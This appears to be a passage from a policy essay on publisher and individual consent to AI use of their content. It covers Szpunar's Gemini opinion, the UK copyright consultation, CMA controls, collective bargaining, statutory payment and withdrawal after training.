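Google argued that a publisher who leaves its site open implicitly agrees to the use of its content for Google's chatbot. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that Szpunar refused to infer consent from silence because Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them could hurt how a site appears in search.

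Publishers can now keep their articles out of both the Gemini app and AI Overviews without losing their place in search. If silence fails as consent only because refusing harms publishers too much, Google's argument gets stronger as that harm shrinks. Publishers would then have to rely more on Simmons's other conditions, starting with whether they knew how Google would interpret their silence.

Szpunar also thought his approach would leave publishers in a "strong bargaining position", since chatbots need news to answer questions about it. Schrepel objects that Szpunar never asks what each side would have left without a deal. By Schrepel's count, 34 of the opinion's 239 points make claims about the market, 18 of those cite nothing, and the opinion mentions none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between Google and publishers. The criticism is fair in Google's case.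 But a publisher can refuse a chatbot company that has no search engine without losing search traffic, so Szpunar's description fits better there, at least for publishers with exclusive reporting.

### Britain's licence rule

In Britain, by contrast, anyone who copies protected works to train a commercial AI model still needs a licence, according to *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. In December 2024 the government proposed replacing this rule with an exception that rightsholders could opt out of, much like the EU's. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected the idea, but they weren't a representative poll, since most came from the creative industries and many used template letters. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the proposal, because other countries have more permissive rules.

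The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, said that the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The government didn't choose a replacement, and said it would gather more evidence and not intervene in the licensing market for now. In August it told the more than 10,000 people who had signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, that it was still reviewing how creators can control the use of their work online. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister to ask which department was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

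On paper, British creators have the opt-in that many of them want, but they may have no way to enforce it against a developer that trains its model in a country with looser rules. The photo agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It lost most of its remaining claims in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

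### Knowing what the choice does

Publishers said they were waiting for click data, which they have had since 1 December. Click counts don't measure what the visits are worth, so the CMA also expects Google to label visits that come from AI features. Suppose 1,000 visitors from AI answers buy 20 subscriptions and 1,000 from ordinary results buy five. An editor who saw only the click counts would badly underestimate what the newspaper would lose by opting out. The CMA preferred labels to a quality score from Google because publishers will trust their own figures more.

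Publishers also need to know what a refusal covers. The CMA requires a clear description of each control and its main exceptions. It understandably dropped the idea of a full list of the products covered, which Google would have had to update constantly. But an editor who wants to know whether last year's refusal applies to a new Google app will have to work it out from a general description.

A publisher cannot determine from click counts or labels what would happen if it opted out of AI answers. Google could find out more easily than anyone else. It has already hidden European news from 1% of its users to measure the effect on its own business. It could offer publishers a similar test by keeping a random half of a site's articles out of AI answers for eight weeks and reporting the visits to both halves. A newspaper could then use the results to decide whether to opt out, without risking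 its whole site.

Individuals often don't even know that they are exchanging their data for a service. In 2015 Facebook stated on its registration page that the service "is and remains free". Laila Medina, another Advocate General, advised the CJEU in November 2026 that a company can't call a service free if users must hand over data for commercial use, according to the CJEU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). Her opinion doesn't bind the judges either. If they agree, users will get a more honest description of the exchange but not better terms. Companies might even welcome treating data as payment, since it makes a subscription fee look like an ordinary alternative price.

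Publishers had been asking for these figures, so the usual objection that nobody reads additional information is much less true of them. It is mostly true of cookie banners, and for individuals a short notice with enough time to respond is probably more useful than a complete one.

### Refusing together

A conditional promise could solve the publishers' dilemma. Each publisher would authorise a group to use the switch on its behalf once, say, 80% of publishers had signed, so nobody would have to go first. The promise would have to be binding, because a publisher that stayed while all the others left would do best.

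Newspapers that withdrew from AI answers together would look like a cartel. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or jointly refuse to supply a customer, because such agreements usually hurt buyers. The newspapers might be resisting a dominant company, or they might be trying to charge more than their articles are worth. A collective of every large publisher could also ignore the small ones.

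Lawmakers can allow joint bargaining within limits. Canada's Online News Act exempts news organisations from parts of competition law when they bargain as a group with a platform, and a single collective now distributes Google's annual payment. Collective bargaining works only if the platform wants what the group is selling, so the exemption didn't help with Meta, which preferred to carry no news.

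Individual creators can license their work through a collecting society. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a collective licence for AI training, for authors and publishers who can't negotiate their own deals. The House of Commons committee chair also asked what the government was doing to support collective licensing for smaller and independent creators. A society can save an illustrator from dealing with every AI company separately, but it has less to offer if the companies believe they can train abroad without paying.

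A data union would do the same for personal data. Anna and Ben, the siblings who each sold information about a family illness for too little, could both have held out for a higher price if one body had bargained for them. Social media users could promise to leave a network together unless it let them refuse AI training, so each would lose much less than by leaving alone. But a union of a few thousand people would have little leverage over a platform with billions of users. It also couldn't sign away its members' right under the GDPR to withdraw consent at any time. That right protects members from a bad union, but it also makes it harder for any union to promise a company anything.

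### Payment set by law

If publishers can't realistically refuse, the law could at least make sure they are paid. Italy lets its communications regulator step in when a publisher and a platform can't agree on a price. Meta challenged this system, but in May 2026 the CJEU accepted the system on several conditions, which PwC's *ECJ* summarises. Publishers must still be able to refuse a licence or grant one for free, and a platform that doesn't use the articles owes nothing. The platform can be required to hand over the data needed to work out a price, and it must not make the publisher's content less visible in search during the talks. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Meta v. AGCOM* describes the regulator's role as rebalancing bargaining power.

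These conditions let publishers license their work for free, which avoids the mistake in Spain's law. Publishers there could not waive the fee, and small newspapers were hurt most when Google News closed. But German publishers used the same right to license for free when they gave in to Google. The Italian rule protects a publisher's visibility only during talks. If they fail, the publisher may need something like the British ban on penalties.

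Szpunar took a similar position on a Belgian law two weeks after his opinion on Gemini. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he would allow supervised negotiations as long as both sides can walk away. The Belgian law also gives authors and performers a separate right to payment from streaming and content-sharing services, which they keep even after assigning their other rights to a producer. He accepted the principle but thought authors and performers must still be able to allow free use. The law doesn't cover AI training. A similar right for AI training would help an illustrator who had signed her copyright over to an agency, because the agency alone would decide whether to license her drawings.

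An arbitrator could settle the price with a method that Australia wrote into its news bargaining code in 2021. Each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of them. In the earlier bargaining example, AI use would have sold for £2,000 a month without a tie. Suppose the arbitrator thinks that price is fair, the publisher asks for £2,800 and the platform offers £1,500. The platform wins because its figure is closer. The publisher would have won with £2,400, so both sides have a reason to name a moderate figure.

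None of this replaces consent as long as the publisher can still say no, but a compulsory licence would, because it lets the platform use every article for a set price. Cohen and Davies proposed mandatory licensing to the CMA, arguing that Europe's right to refuse or demand a fee had failed because publishers were too weak to use it. A publisher that mainly wants revenue may be better off with a compulsory licence than with a right it is too weak to use. But an editor who thinks AI answers will garble an investigation would have to let the platform use it at a price she would have refused.

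Compulsory payment is therefore compensation, and calling it consent would be confusing. It can still be the better policy where refusal is hopeless and the harm is mostly financial. It suits personal data badly, because if Katrin doesn't want a chatbot to learn about her arthritis, a few cents won't change that.

### Withdrawal after training

Withdrawal is simple for grounding but hard after training. The surest way to remove the pool story's influence is to train the model again without it, which nobody will do for one article. A company can reduce the retraining by dividing its data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. It then has to retrain only one model to remove the story. But these smaller models usually perform worse than one large model trained on all the data.

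Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete trained models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled its users, delete the facial-recognition models it had built from their pictures. But Everalbum was fairly small and had broken the rules. It is hard to imagine a regulator ordering Google to delete Gemini because one newspaper withdrew its consent.

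A more realistic rule would make companies record withdrawals and exclude the withdrawn material from every later model. The CMA has done part of this, since its controls also apply to AI services still in development. Companies replace their models often, so a withdrawal could take full effect within a year or two if they also had to retire the old ones. Even then, some of the withdrawn material's influence could survive if a company trained a new model on an old one's output.

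AI companies can argue that one article among billions makes almost no difference, which is surely right for the pool story but less convincing for an illustrator with a recognisable style or a private detail that a model has memorised. Because withdrawal works so badly for training, a company should need clearer agreement before it trains on material than before it uses that material to ground an answer. An opt-out that anyone can use at any time may be enough for grounding but not for training.

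### The case for demanding less

All of these remedies cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. If it cost £50 to reach one website's owner and record an answer, a million websites would cost £50 million, which Google could pay and a new company probably couldn't. Strict consent rules could therefore protect the company whose power made refusal so hard. Schrepel notes that Szpunar also expected individual licences to be expensive and thought a standard tariff might work better. A collective licence whose fee rises with revenue would solve much of this problem. The expense wouldn't justify letting small developers take whatever they like, since an illustrator loses as much to a small company's model as to the same model from a large one.

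A general opt-in could also make AI answers worse for users. Cooper and Arnao point out that the web includes libraries, archives and research collections, which often have nothing to sell and don't compete with Google. Many of them would drop out of AI answers because no one on staff had filled out the form. An answer about a medicine might then rely more on the companies that sell it, since they would be sure to opt in. This is a strong argument against requiring an opt-in for every use, but a much weaker one against asking people before training on their private messages.

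Publishers may also need fair terms more than consent. A newspaper can't realistically refuse electricity, but nobody thinks its contract is void if a regulator keeps the price reasonable. Publishers mostly want readers or money from Google, and a fair price would satisfy many of them even if they could never afford to leave. But a regulator can set a sensible price more easily if it can see what publishers accept when they are free to refuse. The comparison also doesn't extend to individuals, because European law gives them a say over their personal data for reasons that have little to do with price.

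The table covers each remedy separately, but an opt-in combined with a ban on penalties, for example, would do much more than either alone.

| Remedy | Effort | Lost benefits | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controls or crawlers | Remains, and more switches can add to it | Protects the snippet, but AI links still go | Protects the search listing |
| Opt-in | Removes it for people who do nothing | Remains unless the law bans penalties | Remains unless the law bans penalties |
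| Information and time | Makes the choice easier to work out | Measures the loss without reducing it | Remains |
| Collective refusal | The group does most of the work | Shrinks if enough others refuse too | Harder to impose on a large group, but the platform may walk away |
| Payment set by law | No need to refuse in order to be paid | Compensates for it in money | Can cause it if the platform stops using the content |
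| Withdrawal after training | Makes a missed deadline matter less | Remains | Remains |
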